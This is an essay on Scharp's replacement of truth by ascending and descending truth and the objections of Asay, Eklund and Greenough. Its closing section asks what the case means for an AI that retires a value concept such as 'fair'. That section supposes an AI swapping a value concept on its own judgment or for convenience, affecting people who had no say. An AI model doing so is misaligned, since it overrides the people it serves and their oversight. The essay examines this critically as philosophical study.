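We match each physical rod to an ideal rod, and each ideal rod to a number. A longer rod gets a greater number, and two rods joined end to end get the sum of their numbers. Mathematicians can prove that numbers can always be assigned this way and that they are fixed except for the choice of unit.

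For ascending and descending truth, the things people say in a language such as English correspond to the physical rods. An artificial language together with ADT corresponds to the ideal rods, and a xeno model corresponds to the numbers. A linguist matches each English sentence to an artificial sentence that shows its logical form. The English sentence is descending true if the artificial one is descending true in the model. The linguist tries to match them in a way that keeps the class of unsafe sentences as small as possible, and one result is that all sentences without semantic words are safe. Scharp held that this entire system, not just ADT, defines the two concepts and safety.

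He supported this with a passage from Donald Davidson about length. "Longer than" obeys the law that if x is longer than y and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z. But "warmer than" and "later than" obey the same law, so the law cannot be the whole meaning of "longer than". We also need some way of applying the word to actual objects. Nobody would complain that the law does not settle which of two rods is longer, and Scharp can say the same about ADT and "snow is white".

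Scharp would then be making safety part of the meaning, which is the second of the two options Asay considers and a better one than Asay allows. A general rule that every sentence without semantic words is safe would cover sentences nobody has thought of yet, as A1 and D1 already do. The rule implies only that "snow is white" is descending true if snow is white and not ascending true if snow is not white, so whether the sentence is descending true still depends on the color of snow. Scharp's own model of ADT makes sentences without semantic words safe, so he could add the rule without creating a contradiction.

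The rule is also less ad hoc than it may look, because the two successors have to differ only where T-In and T-Out would together lead to a contradiction, which they don't for sentences about snow or pizza. Asay is right that a philosopher could restrict the principles of truth similarly. But in Scharp's view, that philosopher would then have designed a successor to truth, and the question would be whether it is more useful than Scharp's.

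The comparison with length is weaker for sentences that contain semantic words. We can compare the lengths of two rods by laying them side by side, but there is no similar test for whether a truth-teller is descending true. Scharp also admitted that he had no counterpart to the proof that lengths are fixed once we choose a unit, and called his measurement system incomplete to that extent. So different ways of assigning the two statuses could fit everything he says.

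This matters most when Ann endorses a claim she has not heard. She may not know whether it contains semantic words or, if it does, whether it is safe. But people who use "true" run a similar risk, as Kripke's Watergate example shows.

### Can two conditions give a meaning?

In a further argument against AD semantics, Asay imagines a language whose sentences are strings of digits, such as "10251021". If we are told that a string is a sentence if it has at least two digits and its first and last digits are the same, we know that "10251021" is a sentence, but not what it means. If we then learn that it is true if and only if snow is white, we can tell what it means and when we may assert it.

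Asay then considers a condition that is more demanding than truth. An imaginary "Supercyclopedia" contains only facts that a committee of infallible sages unanimously considers important. Knowing what it takes for "10251021" to be included does not tell us what it means. If someone adds that snow has to be white and the committee has to agree that this is important, we do learn the meaning, but only from the part about snow, which is the truth condition.

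Asay thinks ascending truth is like being a sentence, and descending truth is like being in the Supercyclopedia. If snow is white, "Snow is white" is ascending true, but it might be ascending true even if snow were not white. If it is descending true, snow is white, but we don't know what else descending truth requires. We therefore have a sufficient condition for ascending truth and a necessary condition for descending truth, but we can't use either to determine when we may assert the sentence.

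This argument depends on the earlier one about safety. If the rule about semantic words is part of Scharp's theory, then "10251021" is ascending true if and only if snow is white, and descending true if and only if snow is white. Either condition is then as informative as the truth condition was.

A version of the argument still applies to unsafe sentences, though. Both *d* and its negation are always ascending true and never descending true, so they have the same two conditions. Yet they cannot mean the same thing, since one negates the other, and people who accept ADT should assert *d* and deny its negation. In ordinary truth-conditional semantics, a sentence and its negation never have the same truth condition.

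In the 2010 draft, Scharp's principle was that the meaning of a sentence "is or determines" its ascending and descending truth conditions. For unsafe sentences, he has to choose "determines". Different meanings can then determine the same pair of conditions, so the conditions no longer fully specify what a sentence means. This is a drawback for the sentences he introduced AD semantics to handle, though his theory can still assign them conditions without contradicting itself.

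Asay also accuses Scharp of inconsistency. In the published book, Scharp compares philosophers who reject truth-conditional semantics to creationists. But ascending and descending truth conditions are not truth conditions, so Scharp rejects it too, and he replaces it with a theory that no linguist uses. Eklund had already made a similar objection to the meaning argument. Scharp could answer the complaint about linguists by drawing on his 2018 replies, where he recommends the new concepts only to the few specialists who study the semantics of languages with words like "true". He also compares the old semantics to Newton's mechanics, which still explains a great deal although physicists have replaced it as their fundamental theory. But the comparison to creationists is hard to defend, because other critics of truth-conditional semantics can also offer to explain its successes in their own terms.

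### Falling back on "true"

If the new concepts are awkward for everyday endorsement, people could simply go on saying "true". This is Scharp's own advice for most purposes.

Asay argues that Scharp is not entitled to give this advice. Scharp holds that because truth is an inconsistent concept, there is no property of being true. He also holds that a true sentence is one that has this property. Asay concludes that, on Scharp's view, nothing is true, not even "snow is white".

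In Asay's example, Ned has never heard that truth might be inconsistent, but Edna accepts Scharp's view. They see the sentence "Free will and determinism are compatible" on a classroom board, and Ned says, "That's true." Edna agrees with him about free will. If she answers, "Yes, that's true," she asserts something she believes is wrong. If she says that the sentence is not true but that free will and determinism *are* compatible, Ned will wonder whether she knows what "true" means.

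Asay thinks the comparison with mass does not help. Engineers can pretend that objects have Newtonian mass because their predictions will be close to those of relativity. But this shows only that two theories make similar predictions, not that an object almost has the property Newton described. Scharp also does not regard talk of truth as pretence.

Scharp can answer with AD semantics. On this semantics, as in the example of Clancy and the blackboard, a remark that calls an ordinary sentence true can be both ascending true and descending true in its context. If free will and determinism are compatible, Edna's "that's true" has the best status there is, whether we read "true" as "ascending true" or as "descending true", so she has said nothing she should reject. But this answer works only if "true" can apply to sentences even though there is no property of being true, so it depends on Scharp's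 account of how the ordinary word works.

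## What happens to the word "true" and to concepts tied to it?

On Scharp's theory, the ordinary word "true" is assessment-sensitive. In the 2010 draft, he explains this with the word "fun". Suppose Luke says, "Whacking Day is fun," and Raghib overhears him. On an assessment-sensitive theory of "fun", Luke's sentence means the same to everyone, but when Raghib judges it, Raghib's tastes, not Luke's, determine whether it is true. A listener with different tastes could reach a different verdict on the same remark.

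The philosopher John MacFarlane suggested a similar treatment for people who mistake two things for one. If Fred takes two ants for a single ant, a thought he has about "it" may be true from a perspective on which he means one ant and false from a perspective on which he means the other. Scharp thinks everyone who talks about truth is in Fred's position, because they take ascending truth and descending truth to be one property.

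### Judging by two standards

"True" depends on the judge's alethic standard in the way that "fun" depends on the judge's taste. A judge reads "true" as "ascending true" under the ascending standard and as "descending true" under the descending standard. Once the standard has fixed the reading, a linguist can work out whether the sentence is ascending true and whether it is descending true.

Under the ascending standard, the sentence "'Snow is white' is true" means that "snow is white" is ascending true. Under the descending standard, it means that "snow is white" is descending true. If snow is white, both are the case. Both readings are also grounded and therefore safe, so the sentence has the best status whichever standard the judge uses.

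The liar sentence L, "L is not true", becomes the ascending liar *a* under the ascending standard and the descending liar *d* under the descending standard. Both are unsafe, so L is unsafe by either standard (given Pinder's corrected rule for "not"). But ADT refutes *a* and proves *d*, so someone who accepts ADT should reject L if she reads "true" as "ascending true" and accept L if she reads it as "descending true".

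The original derivation of a contradiction from L fails under both standards, at the T-Out step when "true" is read as "ascending true" and at the T-In step when it is read as "descending true". Scharp counts an argument as valid only if it works under every standard, so the liar argument is invalid even though it uses classical logic. He holds that T-In and T-Out are both constitutive of truth and that both have exceptions.

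### Why not a simpler theory?

Many words change their reference in ways that don't depend on who is judging the remark. "Bank" is ambiguous, and "I" refers to whoever is speaking. If "true" worked like either word, the speaker's situation would have to settle whether she meant ascending or descending truth. But Kripke's Watergate example shows that a remark can be paradoxical because of facts that nobody in the conversation knows. Scharp concludes that if "true" worked this way, people would often not know what they were saying. He considers this unacceptable because linguists explain communication by assuming that speakers and hearers can tell what a sentence expresses. On his own theory they can tell, but they don't know that their surroundings make the word unreliable. Gupta's community likewise knew what "up above" meant but didn't know the shape of its planet.

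He also rejects the *error theory*, which holds that every simple sentence of the form "X is true" is false. An argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. If no sentence of this form could be true, the argument "'snow is white' is true, so 'the moon is made of cheese' is true" would be valid.

A closer rival is the simpler version that Scharp applied to Clancy's blackboard. It needs no judge, because the reading of "true" always matches the status that the linguist is working out. He prefers the assessment-sensitive version because of the truth-teller, "this sentence is true". In his model of ADT, the two readings of this sentence have opposite statuses:

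| Sentence | Read as "ascending true" | Read as "descending true" |
|---|---|---|
| "'Snow is white' is true" | Descending true | Descending true |
| "This sentence is not true" | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "This sentence is true" | Descending true | Not ascending true |

The simpler version combines the two readings of the truth-teller, counting it as ascending true because of one and as not descending true because of the other. It classifies the liar the same way. The assessment-sensitive version keeps the readings apart, so it can distinguish a paradoxical sentence from one that is merely odd. Scharp tentatively endorsed the assessment-sensitive version for this reason, but said further data might favour the simpler one.

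Eklund asked why plain indeterminacy would not work equally well. On that view, "true" has several equally good interpretations, and nothing settles which is correct. An argument is valid if, under each interpretation, true premises always lead to a true conclusion. Eklund added that someone could hold this view without believing that truth is an inconsistent concept.

Scharp replied that his theory implies the indeterminacy view but adds to it, and he called his theory the best semantic theory compatible with indeterminacy. He complained that Eklund had not proposed any semantic theory to compare it with. He also pointed out that even if there are other reasons to believe in indeterminacy, inconsistency could still be one.

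The last point is correct, but it does not answer Eklund's challenge. A defender of indeterminacy could accept the table above, call the two columns "interpretations", and distinguish the liar from the truth-teller just as well as Scharp does. Scharp's theory adds only that each judge has a standard, and it is hard to see where ordinary judges would get one. In the draft's example, Clancy decides to use the descending standard, but most people have never heard of it.

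### Is anything true?

Asay argues that on Scharp's view nothing is true, because a true sentence is one that has the property of being true, and there is no such property. He adds that nothing is false either, since falsity has the same defect. He compares Scharp with philosophers who deny that chairs exist and believe only in particles arranged like chairs. They still talk about chairs because it is useful, but they admit that what they say is false. Asay thinks people who accept Scharp's diagnosis could defend their use of "true" only in this way, and would be acting in bad faith if they used it with one another.

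Scharp wants a stronger defence. Asay quotes a 2007 paper in which Scharp argued that if people are permitted to call "grass is green" true, then "true" really applies to some sentences. Scharp's semantics supports this, because if "'snow is white' is true" is descending true by both standards, then by D1 "snow is white" is true.

To keep this result, Scharp has to give up one of Asay's premises. The easier one to give up is the premise that all true sentences share a single property of being true. On an assessment-sensitive theory of "fun", Whacking Day can still be fun even though different judges apply the word by different standards. In the draft, Scharp said only that there is no "normal" property of being true, and he suggested in a footnote that there might be one that depends on people's responses. In his 2021 article, as Asay quotes it, he is less cautious. He says that no property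 comes close enough to satisfying the platitudes about truth, and also that true things have the property of being true. Asay is right that these two claims together imply that nothing is true.

The last chapter of the draft has a further problem, which concerns how Scharp's new concepts apply to sentences that contain the word "true". For simplicity, he provisionally held that such a sentence has a status only relative to a standard, and is therefore neither ascending true nor descending true without qualification. "'Grass is green' is true" and its negation both contain "true", so neither would be ascending true, but A2 requires at least one of them to be. He mentioned a more complicated alternative, on which the judge's standard also affects how the new concepts apply to these sentences. This alternative avoids the conflict and gives "'grass is green' is true" the best status by either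 standard, which he needs to reply to Asay.

### What the comparison with mass supports

Asay objected to the comparison with mass on the grounds that engineers only pretend that objects have Newtonian mass, however close their predictions are to those of relativity. Asay adds that Scharp gives no way to measure how close two *concepts* are. We can't compare the things they apply to, because on Scharp's view Newton's concept of mass applies to nothing.

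A remark in the draft supports this reading of the comparison. Scharp says that people who talk casually about mass understand that they may not be strictly correct, but that what they say is good enough for their purposes. This justifies using the word for practical reasons, which Asay never denied.

Scharp has a better defence of "true" than the comparison with mass. The two successors of mass always differ slightly for a moving object, so a claim about "the" mass of the object is at best approximately right. But ascending and descending truth agree exactly about safe sentences. If someone calls "snow is white" true, her claim is correct on both readings, and she doesn't need to pretend or approximate.

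### When may people go on saying "true"?

Scharp allows people to use "true" whenever the difference between ascending and descending truth is negligible. In one of his examples, Cletus and Brandine are discussing whether to trust their friend Jessica. Cletus says, "Everything Jessica said at lunch yesterday was true." Neither of them knows that one of her remarks was paradoxical. According to Scharp, Cletus has not endorsed that remark, though they both assume that he has. The mistake doesn't matter, because they would still have decided to trust her if they had made the extra effort to distinguish ascending from descending truth. In another example, Edna and Elizabeth are comparing two theories of adjectives, and "true" is one of the adjectives the theories have to explain. They need the new concepts, because ignoring the difference could lead them to choose the wrong theory.

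To say when the difference is negligible, Scharp borrows from the linguist Craige Roberts the idea that every conversation is about some question. The difference matters if the participants assume they need it to answer their question. Otherwise, they may use "true".

This rule is too generous if it is meant to identify when "true" is reliable. People who have never heard of the distinction can't take for granted that they need it, so the rule always lets them use "true", even when this leads them to a wrong answer. The rule works better as a guide to when people can be blamed for using "true". Scharp compares people who don't know the distinction to a man who said in 1500 BC that the Sun goes round the Earth. The man was wrong, but nobody could have expected him to know better.

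According to Scharp, one of the biggest problems for his theory is that speakers are sometimes wrong about what they have committed themselves to. He replies that no theory can agree with everything people believe about truth, because these beliefs conflict. He thinks any good argument that the concept of truth is inconsistent is also an argument that people sometimes make mistakes with the word "true".

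### Does replacing truth mean replacing everything else?

*Conceptual Marxism* is Greenough's name for the view that many ordinary concepts are unfit for philosophical explanation and that philosophers should replace them where they cause trouble. The name alludes to Marx's remark that philosophers had only interpreted the world and that the point was to change it. Greenough argues that Scharp is a more extreme conceptual Marxist than he admits. The argument relies on what Greenough calls the *concept identity principle*, according to which concepts with different central constitutive principles are different concepts. Scharp accepts this principle, which is why he counts ascending truth as a new concept rather than a new version of truth.

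But truth is linked to many other concepts. The draft goes through some of these links and proposes a substitute for each:

| Concept | Familiar link with truth | Scharp's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | If someone has proved a claim, it is true. | If someone has proved a claim, it is ascending true. |
| Inquiry | True beliefs are a worthy goal of inquiry. | Ascending true beliefs are a worthy goal, and so are descending true beliefs. |
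| Belief | It is correct to believe a claim if and only if it is true. | It is correct if the claim is descending true, and only if it is ascending true. |
| Assertion | To assert a claim is to present it as true. | People may assert safe sentences that are ascending true, and unsafe ones that follow from ADT. |

The link between proof and truth can't use descending truth, because ADT proves *d*, which isn't descending true. The rule for belief leaves open whether to believe an unsafe sentence. Scharp needs this because people who accept ADT should believe *d* but not its negation. But when "true" serves to generalise, he makes the reverse choice and replaces "believe something only if it is true" with "only if it is *descending* true". People who adopt the new concepts therefore can't translate "true" mechanically, even within a single sentence about belief.

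Greenough objects that "if someone has proved a claim, it is true" is a constitutive principle of proof. If Scharp changes this principle, then by the concept identity principle he is talking about a new concept instead of proof, and he needs a new word for it. The same goes for belief, assertion, evidence, fact, meaning, possibility and many other concepts. These are linked to further concepts, so Scharp may have to replace every concept that philosophers care about.

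Scharp answered that a principle is always constitutive *of* a particular concept. The principle he used to link proof to ascending truth was constitutive of ascending truth, not of proof. Nobody could think it was part of the concept of proof, since nobody had heard of ascending truth before he introduced it. He could introduce two new concepts and leave all the old ones, including truth, as they were.

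This answers the charge that he has to replace proof, but the old link between proof and truth is still a problem. ADT proves *d*, but *d* is not true if "true" means "descending true". So if the old link is constitutive of proof, as Greenough says, proof has a constitutive principle with exceptions, which would make it an inconsistent concept too. Scharp does believe that belief and assertion are inconsistent concepts. He says that whether they are depends on further evidence about them, and that people need to replace them only if the inconsistency stops the concepts from being useful.

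The draft applies this test to reference, the relation between a name and the thing it names. Scharp presents a paradox due to the philosopher Keith Simmons, which we can simplify to a list of three expressions:

- π
- 6
- the sum of the numbers that the expressions on this list refer to

If the last expression refers to a number *k*, then *k* = π + 6 + *k*, which is impossible. So it doesn't refer to any number. But then the list refers only to the numbers π and 6, so the last expression refers to π + 6. Scharp replaces reference with *ascending reference* and *descending reference*. If *a* is *b*, then the name "*b*" ascending refers to *a*. If "*b*" descending refers to *a*, then *a* is *b*. When we replace "refer" with "descending refer" in the last expression, it ascending refers to π + 6 but doesn't descending refer to anything, and there is no contradiction.

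Scharp also replaces some other concepts. He replaces reference because it has a paradox of its own, not because it is linked to truth.

Greenough also asked about vague words. Suppose a row of coloured patches changes from yellow to red in steps too small to notice. It seems that if one patch is yellow, the next must be too, but this principle implies that the red patch at the end is yellow. If the principle is constitutive of "yellow", then "yellow" is inconsistent, and so is nearly every other vague word. Greenough thought that Scharp would have to replace them all or explain why he treats truth differently. Scharp doubted that such principles are constitutive, because people violate them so often. Even if they are, he would replace only the vague concepts whose inconsistency made them unfit for their purpose.

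### Knowledge as a test case

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In the draft, Scharp explains why neither successor can replace "true" in this definition. "Descending true" would make the definition too strict. We can prove *d*, the sentence "*d* is not descending true", so we seem to know it, but the definition would not count this as knowledge because *d* is not descending true. "Ascending true" would make the definition too loose, because someone could know something that is not the case. Scharp therefore leaves truth out and says that someone knows that p if she believes that p, her belief is justified, and p.

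Although knowledge then seems to need no replacement, Greenough points out that it has its own paradox, the *knower paradox*, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The paradox relies on two principles: if someone knows a claim, it is the case, and if we can prove a claim, we know it. Let *k* be the sentence "nobody knows *k*".

1. Suppose that someone knows *k*.
2. Then nobody knows *k*. (*What people know is the case*, from 1.)
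3. This contradicts the supposition, so nobody knows *k*.
4. Line 3 is *k*, so we have proved *k*, and therefore we know *k*. (*What we can prove, we know*.)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Scharp's definition doesn't remove the contradiction, because it supports both principles. It requires that anything people know be the case, and someone who follows the proof and believes its conclusion has a justified belief in *k*.

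In the draft, Scharp set aside the possibility that knowledge is inconsistent. By 2018, he believed that it is, and that people ought to replace it for some purposes. Greenough suggested using the successors of truth to build a single successor of knowledge, and described two ways of doing this:

- **With ascending truth:** If we can prove a claim, we know it, but a claim that we know only has to be ascending true.
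- **With descending truth:** If we know a claim, it is the case, but being able to prove a claim guarantees that we know it only if we can prove that it is descending true.

Scharp objected to using either ascending or descending truth as the condition for knowledge. If known claims only have to be ascending true, a person could know both *a* and its negation. If they have to be descending true, we can't conclude that we know *d* is not descending true, although we can prove it. He leaned towards replacing knowledge with two concepts, *ascending knowledge* and *descending knowledge*, one for each principle. He had designed his account of safe sentences for truth and saw no reason to expect it to fit knowledge. He also thought that any replacement should deal with the other paradoxes about knowledge, including sceptics' arguments.

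Each of Scharp's objections also applies to one of his own two concepts. His principle for ascending knowledge allows a person to have ascending knowledge of things that are not the case, and his principle for descending knowledge does not guarantee that we have descending knowledge of what we can prove. His pair does have the advantage that people can choose the concept with the feature they need.

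### A smaller repair

Greenough thinks truth itself can be treated less disruptively. Dropping either T-In or T-Out is enough to block the liar paradox, so dropping both looks like "overkill". Greenough proposes to keep the word "true", keep T-In, drop T-Out, and add just one new concept, descending truth, for endorsing claims.

T-Out is the one to drop because a version of the paradox doesn't need T-In. It uses a weaker rule, that any claim we can *prove* is true. T-Out is enough to prove that L is not true, which is L itself, so by the weaker rule L is true. Keeping T-Out therefore means giving up both T-In and the weaker rule, which we can keep if we drop T-Out.

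Greenough's repair produces concepts very similar to Scharp's. A word that obeys T-In but not T-Out behaves like "ascending true", so the repair in effect keeps the word "true" for one of Scharp's replacement concepts. The proposals differ mainly in who would have to change how they speak.

Scharp thinks the repair is hopeless in practice. People won't change how they use such a basic word just to avoid the liar paradox, and he imagines a worldwide public service campaign telling them to stop using "true" as they do now. His own proposal requires only a handful of specialists to learn two new terms. He also thinks the repair would leave a serious gap, because nobody would have a concept like the present one, which works almost everywhere. People would immediately invent another word to do what "true" does now. He compares the repair to forbidding engineers to use Newton's concept of mass,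 so that they would need relativity to design a bridge.

These objections are strong if everyone has to adopt the repair. But Greenough could recommend it only to specialists, as Scharp does with his own proposal, and then no campaign would be necessary. Specialists would have to use "true" in one sense at work and another at home, which is a reason to prefer Scharp's new terms. However, the two senses would differ less than Scharp suggests. Even if T-Out has exceptions, it can still hold for ordinary sentences, so "what she said is true" would usually still commit the speaker to what she said.

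Greenough also questions the concept identity principle itself. Words can survive large changes in meaning, so perhaps a concept can survive the loss of a central principle. Scharp doesn't think his project depends on the answer, because if truth lost T-Out, linguists would still need something like descending truth. But he asks how far such changes could go, since if the concept of truth could survive the loss of any principle, it could presumably also survive the adoption of the principle that only potatoes can be true.

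In a footnote, Greenough favours a solution that leaves the concept of truth unchanged. On this view, truth never obeyed T-Out, and people were wrong to think it did. Scharp could agree with much of this, because by his definition T-Out can be constitutive of truth and still have exceptions. But he believes that T-In has exceptions too, whereas Greenough would keep it for every sentence, including the liar. In classical logic, this means that Greenough has to call L true but deny what it says, because if L were not true, it would follow by T-In that L is true.

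## What would the case suggest for an AI that retired a human value concept?

Scharp designed ascending and descending truth for semantics, and his theory is not about values or AI systems. If an AI replaced a human value concept, such as fairness, with several new concepts, any lesson drawn from the case of truth would be an inference from a different kind of concept.

Scharp believes that many other concepts are inconsistent too, and in *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts* (2020) he includes goodness, justice, virtue and freedom among them. He derives a contradiction from truth but not from any of these, so the list is closer to a conjecture. As with truth, he would replace them only where the inconsistency causes problems, and he told Grossi that no single method of replacement works in every case.

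### Splitting "fair" in two

As an illustration, suppose that "fair" has just two constitutive principles:

- Equal divisions are fair.
- Fair divisions are proportional to contribution.

Suppose two people earn 100 coins together, one contributing 3 units of work and the other 1. A 50/50 division is equal, so it is fair, but it isn't proportional to their contributions, so it is also not fair. These two principles of fairness conflict only when people contribute unequally, much as the rules for "rable" conflict only on red tables.

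The two principles work like T-In and T-Out. We use one to infer that a division is fair, and the other to infer what follows from its being fair. We can therefore split fairness as Scharp split truth. A division is *ascending-fair* if it is equal or proportional, and *descending-fair* if it is both. Every equal division is then ascending-fair, and every descending-fair division is proportional, so each principle holds for one of the successor concepts.

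| Contributions | Division | Ascending-fair? | Descending-fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50/50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | 75/25 | No | No |
| 3 and 1 | 50/50 | Yes | No |
| 3 and 1 | 75/25 | Yes | No |
| 3 and 1 | 62.5/37.5 | No | No |

If the contributions are equal, the successor concepts agree about every division, and an AI could keep using the word "fair". If the contributions are 3 and 1, the successors disagree about 50/50 and 75/25, which are both ascending-fair but not descending-fair. The successors show where the old concept fails, and do so without producing a contradiction, but they don't determine how to divide the coins.

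An AI that used only these two successors would also lose important distinctions that people make when they argue about fairness. The 50/50 and 75/25 splits have the same status, although the first is equal and the second is proportional. The compromise of 62.5/37.5 is not even ascending-fair, so it ranks no higher than giving all the coins to one person, a ranking many people would surely reject.

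### An agent has to act

A linguist can classify a liar sentence as unsafe and stop there, but someone who has to divide 100 coins must still choose a division. If an AI may choose only descending-fair divisions, it has no options when the contributions are unequal. If it may choose any ascending-fair division, it still needs a reason to give one person 25 coins instead of 50. If it refuses to decide, whoever is holding the coins keeps them.

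Such conflicts are also far more common than liar sentences, because people rarely contribute exactly equal amounts to anything.

The middle status could still be useful as a signal. An AI could divide the coins by itself when the successors agree and ask the people concerned when they don't. It would need a reliable way to tell whether they agree, which is what Asay finds missing for truth. This is harder in practice than in the example, where the contributions are given as 3 and 1, because people disagree about whether to count hours, effort or results. An AI that wrongly measured two contributions as equal would see no conflict and would not ask anyone.

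### What is the concept for?

Scharp's case for replacing truth depends on a purpose that the concept of truth serves badly. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) applies a similar method to AI systems and cites Scharp's book as an example of conceptual engineering. It recommends first asking why a concept such as fairness is valuable to have. The answer helps people choose an interpretation of the concept for a particular setting, and then a way to measure it.

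Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans. The bank could check whether two groups receive loans at the same rate. It could also check whether, among people who would fail to repay, the algorithm wrongly approves the same share in each group. Mathematicians have proved that an algorithm can almost never satisfy all such measures of fairness at once. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, equal loan rates sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group, because many of its members received loans they could not afford. Equal rates of wrongly approved loans did not cause this disparity.

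Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to choose between the measures. Rawls allowed some inequalities if they benefit the people who are worst off. In the loan case, his theory favours the measure based on wrongly approved loans, since these do the most damage. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may be worse than a false alarm, which would favour a different measure.

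Unlike the successors of "fair", this method leads to a decision. But that decision depends largely on Rawls's theory, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that they take it for granted. Someone who thinks fairness means giving everyone the same chance of a loan would not accept the result.

They also discuss when to split a concept. A useful split follows a real difference in what the concepts do. It would be pointless to divide justice into "a-justice", for decision procedures whose names begin with the letters A to M, and "b-justice", for the rest. But a lottery for jobs gives everyone an equal chance while ignoring merit, so it can make sense to assess the procedure and the outcome separately. By this standard, "equal" and "proportional" may be better successors of "fair" than the pair in the table, because they keep the same two principles and show which one a division satisfies.

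The harder problem is that people disagree about what a value concept is for. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, Van de Poel (2025) argues that general concepts such as freedom and responsibility have no single well-defined function. They do different things in different settings and are closely tied to other concepts, so nobody can redesign one in isolation. As an example of the dispute this can cause, he cites Ronald Dworkin's proposal for a concept of liberty that would conflict less with justice. Bernard Williams objected that this denied a real political disagreement.

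In a 2025 thesis, Denis Kazankov proposes that a concept's function consists of the effects that motivate people, often unconsciously, to keep using it. If he is right, an AI could not discover the function of "fair" just by asking people why they use the word.

### Keeping the principles and the word

Scharp's requirement that every familiar principle survive in some form seems a sensible precaution for values too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how a value can disappear when each organisation in a chain replaces it with something easier to measure. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Hardly anything people believe about meaningful connection is true of quarterly revenue. If someone had listed those beliefs at the start and checked at each step whether they were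 true of the replacement, the loss would have been obvious.

Few researchers seem to have made such a list. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. The papers rely heavily on people's preferences instead, which may reduce a complicated concept to a choice between two options.

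Scharp's advice to keep the old word also has a precedent outside semantics. The mechanical ventilator let doctors keep a patient's heart beating when the brain showed no activity. They had to decide how to treat such patients and whether they could take their organs for transplants. A Harvard committee introduced the concept of *brain death* to answer these questions. Van de Poel thinks the concept succeeded because the committee did not try to redefine death in general.

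Van de Poel disagrees on this point with Marchiori and Scharp (2024), whose paper *What is conceptual disruption?* studies how technology can interrupt the normal functioning of concepts. By his account, they hold that the response to the ventilator began with a change in the meaning of "death". He replies that any such change was an unintended result of the committee's report.

Van de Poel's reading suggests a cautious policy for an AI. It could use a narrow concept, such as "fair in loan decisions", and keep "fair" everywhere else. But repeating this policy could produce many narrow concepts. Scharp told Grossi that if philosophers replaced three concepts with fifteen, working out how they interact would become far more complicated. The number of pairs alone would rise from 3 to 105.

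### Translating an old goal

An AI might also try to translate its old goals into its new concepts. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to do this for an agent that changes its *ontology*, the model it uses to describe its environment. His example is an agent whose goal is to maintain a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its goal would then no longer have a clear meaning.

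De Blanc assumes the goal is a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to each state in the old model. He looks for a function φ that matches each new state to an old one, or to several, each with a probability. The value of a new state *s* is then U(φ(*s*)), averaged over the possible matches.

To find φ, he also uses a second function that translates in the other direction. With a good pair of functions, we can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as if we had used only the original model. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will observe.

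He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, then discovers that it has five. In the best of ten runs, his program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new corridor's middle location to each of the two old inner locations with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other location had a value of 0, as we would expect.

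If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, the same φ would give that location a value of 1 and the middle location about 0.5. Averaging is reasonable because the uncertainty is about which locations correspond.

The method is less suited to an inconsistent value concept. U has to assign a single number to each old state, but the two principles of "fair" imply that the same 50/50 division is both fair and not fair. Someone has to resolve this conflict before there is a U to translate. De Blanc also judges a translation by how well it preserves predictions. Two people can agree about everything that will happen to the coins and still disagree about whether the division is fair, so preserving predictions would not show that a new concept of fairness is faithful to the old one.

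De Blanc did not consider the problem solved. He called his method ad hoc and noted that it works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

### Who decides?

Eklund has raised a more basic problem about choosing between value concepts. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), he imagines a community whose language is much like English. Its members use "ought" to guide their actions just as we do, but their word applies to different actions. In *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020), he calls their concept *ought\** and asks how we could decide which concept to use. We may say that we ought to use ours, but they may say just as correctly that they ought\* to use theirs.

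Small differences between the concepts would hardly matter. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), Eklund says the problem is serious only if the two conflict extensively. He considers the suggestion that once all the facts about "ought" and "ought\*" are settled, only a decision about what to do remains, and he says he may himself believe that there is no further question.

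An AI that evaluated its own replacement for "fair" would face a similar difficulty. If it had adopted "proportional", it would approve of 75/25 and conclude that the old concept had been too favourable to 50/50. If it had adopted "equal", it would conclude the opposite. Its approval would therefore be poor evidence that the new concept was an improvement. A replacement for truth is easier to evaluate, because linguists can check whether the new semantics agrees with the old one about ordinary sentences.

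Scharp also worries about people's motives for changing concepts. In his example, someone believes that abortion is permissible and infanticide is not, and finds that these views fit badly with her ideas about rights and about how things persist through time. She might then choose a new concept of time to protect her moral views. Scharp says this gives her a reason to change the concept, but not a reason to think the new one is right for the job. He is uneasy about such projects, though he allows that moral reasons may be legitimate because changing a concept is an action. An AI could have a worse motive for replacing "fair" with "equal". "Equal" is easier to apply because no one has to measure contributions, but this convenience has nothing to do with fairness.

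The authority to change a concept matters more for values than for truth. Most people can ignore ascending and descending truth, but if a bank's AI adopts a new concept of fairness, the change affects applicants who had no part in the choice. Van de Poel doubts it is clear who has the authority to redesign such general concepts. *Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) goes further and denies that anyone can design concepts from outside the social practices that sustain them. On this view, people improve concepts by taking part in those practices, so an AI could at most propose a new concept of fairness for people to take up.

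People may be reluctant to accept an AI's decision to retire a value concept. In a 2022 paper on vague words, Scharp and Alison Duncan Kerr argued that people probably won't believe what future AI systems tell them about the exact boundaries of such words unless they can understand how the systems work. People would have even more reason to ask for an explanation if an AI told them that one of their values was defective and that it had stopped using it.
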